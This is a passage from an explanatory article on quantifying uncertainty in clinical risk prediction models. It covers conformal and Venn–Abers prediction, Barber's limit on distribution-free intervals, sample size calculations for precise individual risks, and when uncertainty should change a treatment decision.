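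Riley and colleagues give an example from a test of a model that predicts breast cancer recurrence within five years. At an estimated risk of 0.8, the band ran from 0.78 to 1.00. At an estimated risk of 0.2, it ran from about 0.25 to 0.45, so the whole band was above the estimate. This could be due to chance, or the model may underestimate risk in these patients and need recalibration.

The band describes the average risk of everyone with the same estimate, not the risk of people with this patient's characteristics. Suppose again that half of the patients with an estimate of 20% have a true risk of 5% and the other half have a true risk of 35%. With enough held-out patients, the band would narrow around 20%, even though none of these patients has a true risk of 20%. Researchers can draw separate curves by age, sex or ethnic group, but each curve uses fewer patients and has a wider band.

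The width of the band also does not show how stable the model is. If developers train a model on 500 patients and test it on 50,000, the band can be narrow even if training on a different 500 patients would have given many people very different estimates.

Riley and colleagues suggest telling a patient with an estimate of 0.8 that, among 100 people with the same estimate, between about 78 and 100 will have a recurrence. This treats a range for the average risk as a range for the number of recurrences. If the average risk is 0.78, a group of 100 people will usually have between 70 and 86 recurrences, and nearly half of such groups will have fewer than 78. A more accurate explanation for the patient would be that the average risk among people with this estimate is probably between 78% and 100%.

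### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible outcomes instead of a range of risks. It works with any model. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps for a yes-or-no outcome:

1. Train the model on one group of patients.
2. Apply it to a separate group, called the calibration set (the name has nothing to do with calibration curves). Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the outcome that actually occurred. A patient with an estimated risk of 0.3 scores 0.7 if the event happened and 0.3 if it did not.
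3. Choose a coverage target, such as 90%, and sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 patients, it is the 90th score.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score that each outcome would give, and keep every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With a cut-off of 0.85, three patients would get these sets:

| Estimated risk | Score for "no event" | Score for "event" | Set |
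|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | {no event} |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | {event, no event} |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | {event} |

The sets will contain the actual outcome for at least 90% of new patients on average, however poor the model is. This requires only that the new patients and the calibration patients are exchangeable, as they are when both are drawn at random from the same population. If a new patient's score is ranked together with the 99 calibration scores, it is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the cut-off.

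This guarantee applies to the patient's outcome, not the patient's risk. Even if doctors knew that a patient's true risk was exactly 30%, the set would need to include both outcomes to reach 90% coverage for similar patients, because {no event} would be wrong for 30% of them. A set with both outcomes does not therefore show that the model needs more data. In the table, the doctor learns from it only that the estimated risk is between 0.15 and 0.85, which is less informative than the estimate of 0.20.

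### Rare events and separate cut-offs

If 7% of patients have the event, the answer "no event" for everyone already reaches 93% coverage. More generally, if a method misses a share α of all outcomes and the event rate is μ, the share of events it covers can be as low as

1 − α/μ

or zero if this is negative. With a 90% target and an event rate of 20%, the sets could miss half of the events. With an event rate of 7%, they could miss all of them.

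*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) found nearly this result in 106,488 intensive care records from 82 American hospitals, where about 9% of patients died. The prediction sets from a gradient boosting model contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients overall, close to the 90% target, but included death for only 15.5% of the patients who died.

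Using a separate cut-off for each outcome solves this problem, because the target then applies to each outcome separately. The computer decides whether to include "death" in a new patient's set by comparing the patient's score for death with the scores of calibration patients who died. It does the same for survival, using the calibration patients who survived. All figures in the table are percentages.

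| Cut-offs | Survivors covered | Deaths covered | Only "survival" | Only "death" | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all patients | 97.1 | 15.5 | 93.5 | 1.7 | 0 | 4.8 |
| One for each outcome | 89.6 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 15.6 | 24.6 | 0 |

With a single cut-off, some patients got an empty set, which happens when the cut-off is below 0.5. If the cut-off is 0.3, a patient with an estimated risk of 0.4 scores 0.4 for survival and 0.6 for death. Both scores exceed the cut-off, so the set includes neither outcome. The patients with empty sets were therefore those with estimated risks near 0.5, whose outcomes were the hardest to predict.

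The class-specific sets covered both outcomes well, but a doctor could easily misread 90% coverage as a 90% chance that a particular patient's set is right. About 10% of survivors had a set that contained only "death". Because survivors far outnumbered patients who died, they made up roughly 60% of the patients with this set.

Average coverage for each outcome can still hide large differences between risk groups. Among the third of patients with the lowest estimated risks, the class-specific sets covered almost none of the deaths. When You and colleagues used separate cut-offs for each combination of outcome and risk third, the sets covered 90.8% of deaths overall and 91.6% in the low-risk third. However, the sets for 63.7% of all patients then included both outcomes.

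Group-specific cut-offs work the same way for groups of patients. The intensive care study grouped patients by whether their records included a certain measurement, such as urine output. For logistic regression, coverage in the group further from the 90% target was off by 4.0 percentage points without group-specific cut-offs and 2.1 points with them. Within individual hospitals, the average improvement was only about half a point. A group can meet the target overall without meeting it in each hospital, because coverage of 80% in one hospital and 100% in another averages to 90%.

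This approach needs enough calibration patients in each group. With a 90% target and fewer than nine calibration patients in a group, the cut-off in step 3 falls beyond the last score, and the prediction set for everyone in that group includes both outcomes. Millar and colleagues applied race-specific conformal prediction to synthetic breast cancer data. In the sample of 1,200 people, the smallest racial group would have had only two or three.

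Even for a whole population, the 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn, and a hospital usually draws only one. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue. With calibration sets of 10 images, 19% of the sets led to coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that theory predicts. The cut-off with 10 images is the highest score, so coverage falls below 85% when all 10 scores are among the lowest 85% in the population, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰. The problem disappeared with calibration sets of 200 images.

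Class-specific cut-offs are less reliable when the calibration set contains few events. At an event rate of 7%, a calibration set of 1,000 patients contains about 70 events, so the coverage of events can easily be 3 or 4 percentage points off target.

### Clinical results at home and in new hospitals

Conformal prediction is most useful when the predictors nearly determine the answer, as they often do in diagnosis. Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, applied it to multiple sclerosis, which often begins with separate relapses and later becomes steadily progressive. They trained a random forest on data from the Swedish registry to tell the two stages apart at each hospital visit. They calibrated it on 720 patients and tested the prediction sets on 28,323 visits by another 3,595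 patients.

With a target of 93%, the sets contained only the correct diagnosis at 92.1% of visits, only the wrong one at 7.3% and both at 0.5%. Coverage was therefore 92.6%, very close to the target. But the researchers had chosen the target that gave the most sets with only the correct diagnosis, so few sets indicated uncertainty by including both, and about 14 times as many contained only the wrong one.

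The errors were also concentrated in a few patients. 118 patients (3.3% of the test set) accounted for 57% of the visits at which the model's diagnosis of the progressive stage was counted as an error. Some of these diagnoses may have been right, because doctors typically recognise this stage about three years late. Coverage can be 93% across all visits but lower for some patients.

Coverage can fall sharply in a hospital with different patients or measurements. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026), five models for chronic kidney disease were trained on patients from a hospital in India. In other patients from the same dataset, the models had coverage of 80% to 98%, against a target of 90%, and their prediction sets contained an average of 0.92 to 1.07 diagnoses. Among 97 patients in Boston, coverage was 21% to 25%.

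The Boston prediction sets gave doctors little warning because they did not become larger. Their average size was between 0.47 and 1.00 diagnoses. The logistic regression gave every patient a single diagnosis and was right for 23.7% of them. The same share of patients had kidney disease, so diagnosing everyone with kidney disease would have had the same coverage. The gradient boosting model gave more than half of the patients an empty set, which a doctor could at least have recognised as a problem.

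This was an extreme test because the Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 predictors, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian data, and because kidney disease was far more common in the Indian data (62.5%). *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports a milder decline. On a new set of images, coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2%, even though the average set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 diagnoses. In the intensive care study, the 89.5% coverage came from hospitals that had contributed no training or calibration patients. That study's calibration set had more than 10,000 patients from several hospitals in the same database, which probably helped.

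A hospital can restore coverage by using data from its own patients to choose the cut-off, but the sets may then be less informative. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* describes a model that sorts pancreatic tumours into two types. In a new group of patients, its coverage was 84.7% against a target of 95%. A cut-off based on 37 of the new patients raised coverage to 98.4%, but the share of patients whose set did not contain exactly one type rose from 0.7% to 61%.

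### Venn–Abers prediction

Venn–Abers prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and Ivan Petej developed, also uses a separate calibration set, but it returns a pair of probabilities instead of a set of outcomes. It uses isotonic regression, which pools patients with neighbouring risk estimates and calculates the event rate in each pool, so that the rates never fall as the estimates rise.

For a new patient, the computer first adds the patient to the calibration set as someone without the event, fits the isotonic regression and records p₀, the event rate in the patient's pool. It then repeats this as if the patient had the event and records p₁. Suppose the pool contains the same 20 calibration patients in both fits, 4 of whom had the event. Then p₀ = 4/21 = 0.19 and p₁ = 5/21 = 0.24.

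The guarantee concerns the probability that matches the patient's outcome. Suppose that, once the outcomes are known, we keep p₁ for every patient who had the event and p₀ for everyone else. The probabilities we keep are perfectly calibrated, so among patients for whom we keep 0.2, 20% are expected to have had the event. Like the conformal guarantee, this holds for any model, as long as the new patients and the calibration patients are exchangeable. But a doctor cannot know in advance which probability to use. One common solution is to combine them into a single estimate:

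p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

which gives 5/22, or 0.23, in the example.

The distance between p₀ and p₁ measures only how much one extra patient can change the pool's event rate. The guarantee does not place the patient's true risk between the two values, although they look like an uncertainty interval. With 4 events among 20 patients, a 95% interval for the event rate would run from about 0.08 to 0.42, far wider than the pair. Even that interval describes only the average risk in the pool, whose members may have quite different true risks.

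### Barber's theorem

The conformal and Venn–Abers guarantees do not depend on the form of the model. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) asked whether an interval around each patient's true risk could have the same kind of guarantee.

Let X be a new patient's predictor values, π(X) the true risk, Y the outcome (1 for an event and 0 for no event), and C(X) the interval that a method calculates from n training patients. All the patients are independent draws from the same population. The method provides a distribution-free interval if

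probability that C(X) contains π(X) ≥ 1 − α, for every possible population

Here α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The requirement is fairly weak, because the probability is an average over patients and the interval may miss more often for some of them. Barber proved that any method that meets it must also satisfy

probability that C(X) contains Y ≥ 1 − α

for every population in which no exact combination of predictor values has a positive probability. Since Y is always 0 or 1, the interval must usually reach one end of the scale. An interval from 0.25 to 0.35 contains neither 0 nor 1, so the method can give intervals like this to at most 5% of patients on average.

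Two imaginary populations of a million patients each show why. No two patients have the same predictor values. In population A, everyone has a true risk of 30%. In population B, 300,000 patients are certain to have the event and 700,000 are certain not to, with no pattern in their predictor values. A random sample of 1,000 from either population would contain about 300 events scattered without a pattern, so no method could tell the populations apart. Every true risk in B is 0 or 1, so valid intervals there must nearly always contain 0 or 1. Because the method can't distinguish A from B, it would have to produce the same wide intervals in A.

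Barber also calculated the smallest possible average width of such intervals. If everyone has the same true risk t, with t no greater than 0.5, the minimum width for a 95% interval is

1 − 0.05/(2t) if t is above 0.05, and t/0.10 otherwise

| True risk of every patient | Minimum average width of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 |
| 7% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.95 |

A larger training sample cannot reduce the minimum average width, because the formula does not depend on the number of patients. If every patient's risk is 50%, a method could match the minimum by ignoring the data and giving 95% of patients the interval from 0 to 1 and the rest an empty one. Risks differ between patients in real populations, but if they all lie between 20% and 80%, the average width must still be at least 0.88.

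The theorem applies when the predictors include continuous measurements, so that two patients essentially never have exactly the same values. The foot ulcer model has only eight combinations of predictor values, each shared by many patients, so the theorem does not rule out useful intervals for it.

### What an individual interval has to assume

Narrower intervals for such models require assumptions about how risk relates to the predictors. One such assumption, used for the CRASH interval, is that the model's equation has the right form. If it does, quadrupling the number of patients halves the typical error.

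A weaker assumption is that risk changes only gradually, so that patients with similar predictor values have similar risks. This rules out population B, but the price is high. Barber gives the typical error of a method that averages the outcomes of the most similar patients as roughly proportional to

n^(−1/(2 + d))

where d is the number of predictors. With six predictors, halving the error would take 2⁸ = 256 times as many patients.

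Bayesian intervals depend on a prior as well as the model's equation, and bootstrap intervals depend on a modelling method that can approximate the true pattern with the available data. All these intervals also assume that the new patient comes from the same population as the training patients and is measured with the same methods.

Held-out data can show that some of these assumptions are wrong. If a model treats the effect of age as a straight line when risk rises steeply after 70, a calibration curve for older patients will show more events than the model predicted. But researchers can check only the groups they think to examine and that include enough patients, so a model that passes every check may still produce an interval that misses a particular patient's true risk.

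## How large a training sample precise individual risks require

Developers can reduce estimation uncertainty by recruiting more patients, but they usually have to fix the number before the study starts. Many long used a rule of thumb of at least ten events for each weight in the model. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size formulae for developing a multivariable prediction model*, proposed replacing it with a formula for how much a model is likely to overfit, which means picking up chance patterns that make its estimates too extreme for new patients. The formula became one of three minimum criteria, which developers can apply with the program pmsampsize.

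### The minimum criteria

The program calculates how many patients each criterion requires and recommends the largest number:

1. The study should estimate the overall event rate to within 5 percentage points.
2. The weights should need shrinking by no more than 10% on average to suit new patients.
3. The model's fit should be only slightly better in the training data than in new patients, with a difference of at most 0.05 in Nagelkerke's R², a measure of explained variation between 0 and 1.

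The first criterion depends only on the event rate. It requires 221 patients for the 17.4% rate in the kidney injury example. The second usually requires the most patients. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* gives the estimate of shrinkage behind it, which comes from van Houwelingen and le Cessie:

S = 1 − p / LR

Here p is the number of candidate weights, not counting the constant. LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits the training outcomes than a model without predictors. A useless predictor raises LR by about 1 on average, so p/LR is roughly the share of the fit that is due to chance. The criterion limits this share to a tenth. Solving for the number of patients gives

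n = p / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

where R² is the Cox–Snell version of explained variation, which the program can work out from the event rate and the expected c-statistic. The foot ulcer model has three weights, an event rate of 5.9% and an expected c-statistic of 0.77. Its R² is about 0.058, and the program asks for 453 people, of whom about 27 would develop an ulcer.

Weaker models need more data. Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*, describe a lung cancer model with 49 weights, an event rate of 5% and a c-statistic of only 0.68. It needs 21,586 people, more than twice the 9,800 that the rule of ten events per weight would give. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk* assumes stronger predictors for its planned model of pregnancy complications, which has 118 weights, and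 calculates a sample size of 12,196 people, or about eight events per weight.

All three criteria concern averages over the whole population, so a study can meet them and still produce very wide intervals for some patients, as the foot ulcer model does for patients with all three signs.

### Solving the variance formula for n

Riley and colleagues proposed a further calculation for individual risks in July 2025. It has five steps:

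1. List the core predictors, which earlier research has shown to matter, and any characteristics needed for fairness checks, such as ethnicity.
2. Describe how the values of these predictors occur together, using an existing dataset, a pilot study or synthetic data.
3. Write down a "core model", an equation that gives each person's assumed true risk.
4. Calculate the information per patient, the matrix I from the regression formula.
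5. Calculate everyone's interval for a given sample size, or choose a width and solve for the sample size.

For the second option in step 5, the developers rearrange the variance formula:

n = x I⁻¹ x′ / target variance of LP

The foot ulcer patient with all three signs has a risk of 0.49. An interval 0.1 wide around that risk requires a standard error of about 0.10 for the linear predictor, which is a variance of 0.010. For this patient, x I⁻¹ x′ is about 91, so n is about 9,100. The researchers' program, pmstabilityss, calculates that 9,126 people are needed to keep everyone's interval no wider than 0.1. That is 20 times the minimum, because of a group that makes up 2.1% of people with diabetes.

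### Why the threshold changes the answer

Such precision may not change anyone's treatment. At the 6% threshold for preventive treatment, doctors would treat the patient with all three signs even though the interval runs from 0.28 to 0.70. More data can change decisions only for patients whose uncertainty distribution crosses the threshold.

The table shows the probability of misclassification with 453 people at two thresholds, calculated from the covariance matrix given earlier.

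| Signs | Share of people | Risk | Threshold 6% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 0.02 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Missing pulse | 18% | 0.04 | 19% | under 1% |
| Insensitive foot | 12% | 0.06 | 45% | under 1% |
| Insensitive foot, missing pulse | 6% | 0.12 | 4% | 8% |
| Previous ulcer | 2% | 0.13 | 4% | 18% |
| Missing pulse, previous ulcer | 1% | 0.24 | under 1% | 34% |
| Insensitive foot, previous ulcer | 3% | 0.32 | under 1% | 7% |
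| All three | 2% | 0.49 | under 1% | under 1% |

Riley and colleagues consider 453 people enough for the 6% threshold. A threshold of 20% might suit a treatment that is expensive or has side effects, but at that threshold they are concerned about patients whose only sign is a previous ulcer. With 453 people, the interval for these patients runs from about 0.05 to 0.30. Narrowing it to a width of 0.15 requires a variance of about 0.103, and therefore 1,224 people. This would lower these patients' probability of misclassification from 18% to about 7%.

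Counting patients instead of groups changes the comparison. Averaged over everyone in the table, the probability of misclassification is about 9% at the 6% threshold and 1.5% at the 20% threshold, because far more people have risks near 6% than near 20%. Riley and colleagues point out that uncertainty close to the threshold is unavoidable without an enormous sample. Mistakes there also matter little, because the benefits and harms of treatment nearly balance. But patients with only a missing pulse make up 18% of the population, and a sample of 1,224 would lower their probability of misclassification from 19% to about 8%. The case for a larger sample is therefore not obviously weaker at 6% than at 20%.

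### Checking a dataset that already exists

Developers who already have data can use the method to decide whether the dataset is large enough. For the kidney injury model without ethnicity, the minimum criteria ask for 511 patients, and the Boston dataset has 20,413. Riley and colleagues compared the two sizes at a risk threshold of 10%:

| | 511 patients | 20,413 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean width of the 95% interval | 0.17 | 0.027 |
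| Widest interval | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Mean probability of misclassification | 0.13 | 0.022 |

With 511 patients, a typical interval for someone with a risk of 0.2 would run from about 0.1 to 0.4. The full dataset is 40 times as large, and its intervals are about one-sixth as wide, as expected from the square root rule. The researchers consider the full dataset more than sufficient. The highest probability of misclassification is 0.50 at both sample sizes, because some patients have risks almost exactly at the threshold.

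Riley and colleagues have extended the method to time-to-event outcomes, where some patients are censored, by assuming that each person's event rate stays constant over time. For a model of breast cancer recurrence within five years, the minimum criteria require 355 patients. With that sample, the mean probability of misclassification at a 20% threshold would be 0.18 among people with a risk of up to 30%. Keeping their intervals no wider than 0.2 would require about 920 patients and lower that probability to 0.12. The recurrence rate in the example data was not constant, but a Weibull model, which lets the rate rise or fall, gave almost the same average interval width (0.291, compared with 0.286 under a constant rate).

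### Simulating the whole study

The variance formula applies to regression without penalties or predictor selection. In April 2026, Riley and colleagues published a simulation framework that works for any method. The developers specify a reference model, which plays the part of the truth, and use it to generate outcomes for a large population of at least 100,000 people. They then simulate a training sample of the planned size, build a model on it exactly as they intend to in the real study, and apply the model to the large population. After about 1,000 repeats, they can examine three things:

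- how much worse the models perform than the reference model
- how much each person's estimate varies
- how often a model meets a chosen target, which the paper calls assurance

One such target concerns the calibration slope, the value of b when researchers fit the recalibration equation, a + b × LP, to the outcomes of new patients. The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

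The paper's example was the pre-eclampsia simulation described earlier. The minimum criteria require 456 women, which should give plain logistic regression an average slope of 0.9. The table shows the slopes of the 1,000 models of each kind at that sample size.

| Method | Average slope | Chance of 0.9 to 1.1 | Chance of 0.85 to 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
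| Ordinary ridge | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Bayesian ridge | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Lasso | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Random forest, trees 3 questions deep | 1.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest, trees 15 questions deep | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting, trees 15 questions deep | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The Bayesian ridge has a perfect slope on average, but a team with one sample of 456 women has only an even chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. (One passage in the paper gives this chance as 0.70, which contradicts the paper's tables.) Raising the chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 to 90% would take about 1,000 women.

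The zeros for the tree-based models are easy to misread. With only 75 women, the shallow forest had an average slope of 0.97 and a 40% chance of falling in the narrower range, the best of any method. Two faults probably cancelled out, since overfitting made the estimates too extreme while the short trees kept them too close to the average. With 456 women, the overfitting shrank but the other fault remained, so the slope got worse even though the average error fell from 0.12 to 0.09. A developer who planned by the slope alone would conclude that the forest needs less data. Recalibration could largely correct a slope that is consistently too high or too low, but it would not improve how well the forest ranks patients.

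### Allowing for an unlucky sample

*Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, 2025) bases the calculation on this variation between samples. It suggests choosing a sample size that gives, for example, an 80% chance of a calibration slope between 0.85 and 1.15.

The change matters most for models with few predictors. In simulations with an event rate of 10% and a c-statistic of 0.7, samples that gave a median slope of 0.9 had about an 80% chance of an acceptable slope with 20 predictors, 73% with 12 and 54% with four. The standard calculation gives a smaller sample size when there are fewer predictors, and the slope varies more in small samples. With four predictors, raising the chance of an acceptable slope to 80% took 2.7 times as many patients.

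Pavlou and colleagues also give an approximate formula for this variation:

variance of slope ≈ s² / [2φ(1 − φ) × n × z²] + 2s² / (n − 2)

Here s is the expected slope, φ is the event rate, and z is the standard normal value whose cumulative probability equals the c-statistic. For the foot ulcer model with 453 people, the variance is about 0.033 and the standard deviation about 0.18, so the chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 is only about a half. With 1,224 people, it rises to roughly three quarters.

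The standard formula also underestimates the number of patients needed when the c-statistic is high. Pavlou and colleagues report that the sample may need to be 20% larger at a c-statistic of 0.8 and twice as large at 0.9. They propose entering a lower, adjusted c-statistic to correct most of the error.

They tested both calculations on the records of 16,679 patients who had heart valve surgery, 7% of whom died in hospital. For a model with 11 predictors, the standard calculation gave a sample size of 2,250 patients and the new one gave 2,740. In 200 random samples of each size, the median slope and the chance of an acceptable slope were close to their targets.

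### Sample sizes in practice

Many published models don't meet even the minimum. Tsegaye and colleagues reviewed 36 studies from December 2022 that used machine learning to predict yes-or-no outcomes in cancer. Only one justified its sample size. Seventeen reported enough information for the reviewers to calculate the minimum for a regression model, and five of those met it. The median study had 302 fewer events than it needed. The true shortfall is probably larger, because machine learning usually needs more data than regression and because the reviewers had to use the studies' own c-statistics, which may be too high.

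An earlier review, *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, covered 152 models from 2019. The median number of events per predictor was 8 for regression models but only 3.4 for other machine learning models and 1.7 for ensembles, even though these methods need more data than regression.

### The assumed true model

All of these calculations start by assuming a true model, even though the study is meant to find that model. This is least of a problem when developers are updating an existing model, as in the foot ulcer example. For kidney injury, earlier papers reported too little about the predictors' effects, so Riley and colleagues gave every predictor a weight of the same size and scaled the weights to match a c-statistic of 0.78. The resulting equation predicts a lower risk for patients with high blood urea nitrogen, which is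 usually a sign of poor kidney function.

An optimistic assumption leads to a sample that is too small. If the foot ulcer model's c-statistic were 0.70 instead of 0.77, the minimum sample would be about 900 people instead of 453. Calculations for individual risks also depend on how often each combination of predictor values occurs, which matters much less in calculations for the calibration slope. In the breast cancer example, replacing the 220 pilot patients with a synthetic dataset modelled on them raised the mean probability of misclassification in the low-risk group from 0.18 to 0.22.

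Developers who are unsure of the reference model can repeat the calculation with several plausible models or build the uncertainty into the simulation. In the pre-eclampsia example, Riley and colleagues drew the reference model at random from four versions, with c-statistics from 0.71 to 0.82. For the lasso with 456 women, the average interval width rose only from 0.24 to 0.26. But the four versions had the same event rate and the same relative weights, so the test left out much of the uncertainty developers would face. A simple logistic reference model also favours regression, so Riley and colleagues suggest adding interactions and non-linear effects if developers plan to use a more flexible method.

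The planned sample size is therefore a first estimate. As data come in, developers can refit the model, plot its performance against sample size (a learning curve), and use the bootstrap to see how much individual estimates still vary. Neither the sample size calculation nor these checks account for model or applicability uncertainty.

### When the sample is out of reach

For rare diseases, there may not be enough patients to meet the required sample size. The simplest remedy is to consider fewer predictors. For a given R², the sample size required by the second criterion is proportional to the number of weights, so dropping half of the pregnancy model's 118 weights would roughly halve the minimum of 12,196, if the dropped predictors add little to R². Developers should use earlier research to choose which predictors to drop, because choosing them with the same small dataset brings back the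 uncertainty.

Developers can also recruit a larger share of patients from minority groups than those groups make up in the population. Riley and colleagues suggest this in the time-to-event paper as a way to narrow the intervals for those groups. The sample then no longer represents the population, so developers have to recalibrate the model's overall risk afterwards.

Penalties and other kinds of shrinkage only partly make up for a small sample. Pavlou and colleagues multiplied all the weights by a single shrinkage factor estimated with the bootstrap. With six predictors and the sample size given by the standard calculation, this raised the chance of an acceptable calibration slope only from 60% to 65%, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of the factor. With ten predictors, it would have reduced the required sample from 2,460 to about 2,000. They recommend using shrinkage but calculating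 the sample size as if it would not be used.

If the intervals would still be too wide for the decision at hand, Riley and colleagues think nobody should recommend the model for individual patients. Researchers can use the data as a pilot for a larger study, to estimate how the predictors are distributed and roughly how strong they are.

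## Whether uncertainty should change a clinical decision

Some statisticians doubt that doctors need uncertainty intervals. In their textbook *Medical Risk Prediction Models* (2021), Gerds and Kattan think that confidence intervals around predicted risks have limited use, mainly because of problems interpreting them. They note that many clinicians and statisticians nevertheless insist on these intervals. Riley and colleagues favour intervals but concede that one may often be an unnecessary complication for a patient, citing the book and an earlier letter by Kattan, *Doc, what are my chances?* (2011). The patient's outcome is uncertain whatever the risk, and an interval adds a second kind of uncertainty.

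Decision analysis supplies a more basic objection, which would hold even if everyone understood the interval perfectly. Suppose a treatment does an amount of good B to a patient who would otherwise have the event, and an amount of harm H to a patient who would not. For a patient with a true risk of p, the expected gain from treatment is

pB − (1 − p)H

The gain is zero at the risk threshold, where the odds p/(1 − p) equal H/B, so a threshold of 10% means that B is nine times H. Because the gain is linear in p, its average over an uncertainty distribution equals the gain at the mean risk. A patient whose risk is certainly 9% therefore has the same expected gain as a patient whose risk is equally likely to be 5% or 13%. With a 10% threshold, that gain is negative, so neither patient should have the treatment.

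In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe a statistician who has to catch a train. One bus gets to the station on time 70% of the time and the other 67%, and the difference is far from statistically significant. The statistician should still take the first bus, because they have to take one of them and the only alternative to choosing the one more likely to be on time is to toss a coin.

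The argument is sound when someone must choose now between treating and not treating. However, it relies on the mean of the uncertainty distribution, which most risk calculators do not report, and it leaves out the option of gathering more information first. It also does not account for ambiguity aversion, the preference some people have for a known risk over an unknown risk with the same average.

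### What it would be worth to know the true risk

Net benefit puts a number on the value of finding out more. For n patients and a risk threshold of t, it is

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

A true positive is a treated patient who would have had the event, and a false positive is a treated patient who would not. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, because patients and doctors weigh harms differently. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) calls a model suitable for clinical use if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable preferences.

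Treating one patient with a true risk of p adds, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

For the patient whose risk is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.13, the mean risk is 0.09, which is below the treatment threshold of 0.10. Treating would have an expected net benefit of −0.01/0.9 = −0.011, and not treating has a net benefit of 0, so the doctor should not treat. If the doctor could learn the true risk, they would treat only if it was 0.13, for a net benefit of 0.03/0.9 = 0.033. There is a 50% chance of that, so knowing the true risk would add 0.017 to the net benefit on average. For 1,000 such patients, this is equivalent to treating 17 more people who need it, without treating anyone unnecessarily.

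The table compares this patient with three others at the same threshold.

| Two equally likely risks | Mean | Best choice now | Value of learning the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.13 | 0.09 | No treatment | 0.017 |
| 0.085 or 0.095 | 0.09 | No treatment | 0 |
| 0.095 or 0.115 | 0.105 | Treatment | 0.003 |
| 0.15 or 0.55 | 0.35 | Treatment | 0 |

The first two patients need the same decision today, but only the first could benefit from further information. This is the main reply to the decision-analytic objection, and its proponents accept it. Vickers and colleagues recommend choosing the option with the highest expected utility, regardless of the uncertainty, and using the uncertainty to decide whether more research is worthwhile. Riley and colleagues quote them in support of reporting uncertainty intervals.

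Riley and colleagues also suggest looking at how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the threshold. If the split is 60% to 40%, for example, the doctor might want more information before acting. But the split alone can mislead. The first and third patients in the table both have an even split, yet knowing the true risk is six times as valuable for the first. The third patient's possible risks are so close to the threshold that a wrong decision would do little harm.

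Whether uncertainty should change a decision depends as much on the patient's risk threshold for acting as on the width of the interval. Riley and colleagues describe an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. Given this estimate, an 85-year-old man with several other illnesses might decide against a biopsy, whereas a healthy 40-year-old might ask for more information. The older man has less to gain from finding a cancer, so his threshold may be above the whole interval, while the younger man's probably lies inside it.

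The kind of information the doctor could get also matters. A larger study would narrow the interval, but the patient cannot wait for one. A further test on the patient adds a new predictor, and its value depends little on the interval's width. Suppose enormous studies have shown that a patient's risk is exactly 9%. A blood test might still reveal that the patient belongs to the 20% of such people with a risk of 29%, rather than the 80% with a risk of 4%. The test would be worth 0.2 × 0.19/0.9 = 0.042, even though the interval has no width. The width of the interval therefore does not show whether a test is worth doing.

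### A biopsy decision close to the threshold

Uncertainty can also change the decision a doctor should make now, because the mean of the uncertainty distribution can differ from the risk the model's equation gives. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer was at least 5%. A logistic regression equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, which favours the biopsy. His bootstrap distribution has a mean of 4.7% and a median of 4.3%, which both favour no biopsy. Riley and colleagues regard the mean as the more accurate estimate.

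The direction of the change is surprising, because averaging over symmetric errors in the linear predictor moves a risk towards 0.5, as it did in Sadatsafavi and Riley's heart attack example. It should have raised this man's risk, to about 0.057 if the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5.

The man's estimated risk fell because most of the bootstrap models gave him a lower risk than the original equation did. Their median estimate was 0.043, whereas it would have been 0.051 if half had given him a higher risk than the original equation and half a lower one. The mean was higher than the median, as expected, but at 0.047 it was still below the original estimate. Without the shift in the median, the decision would not have changed.

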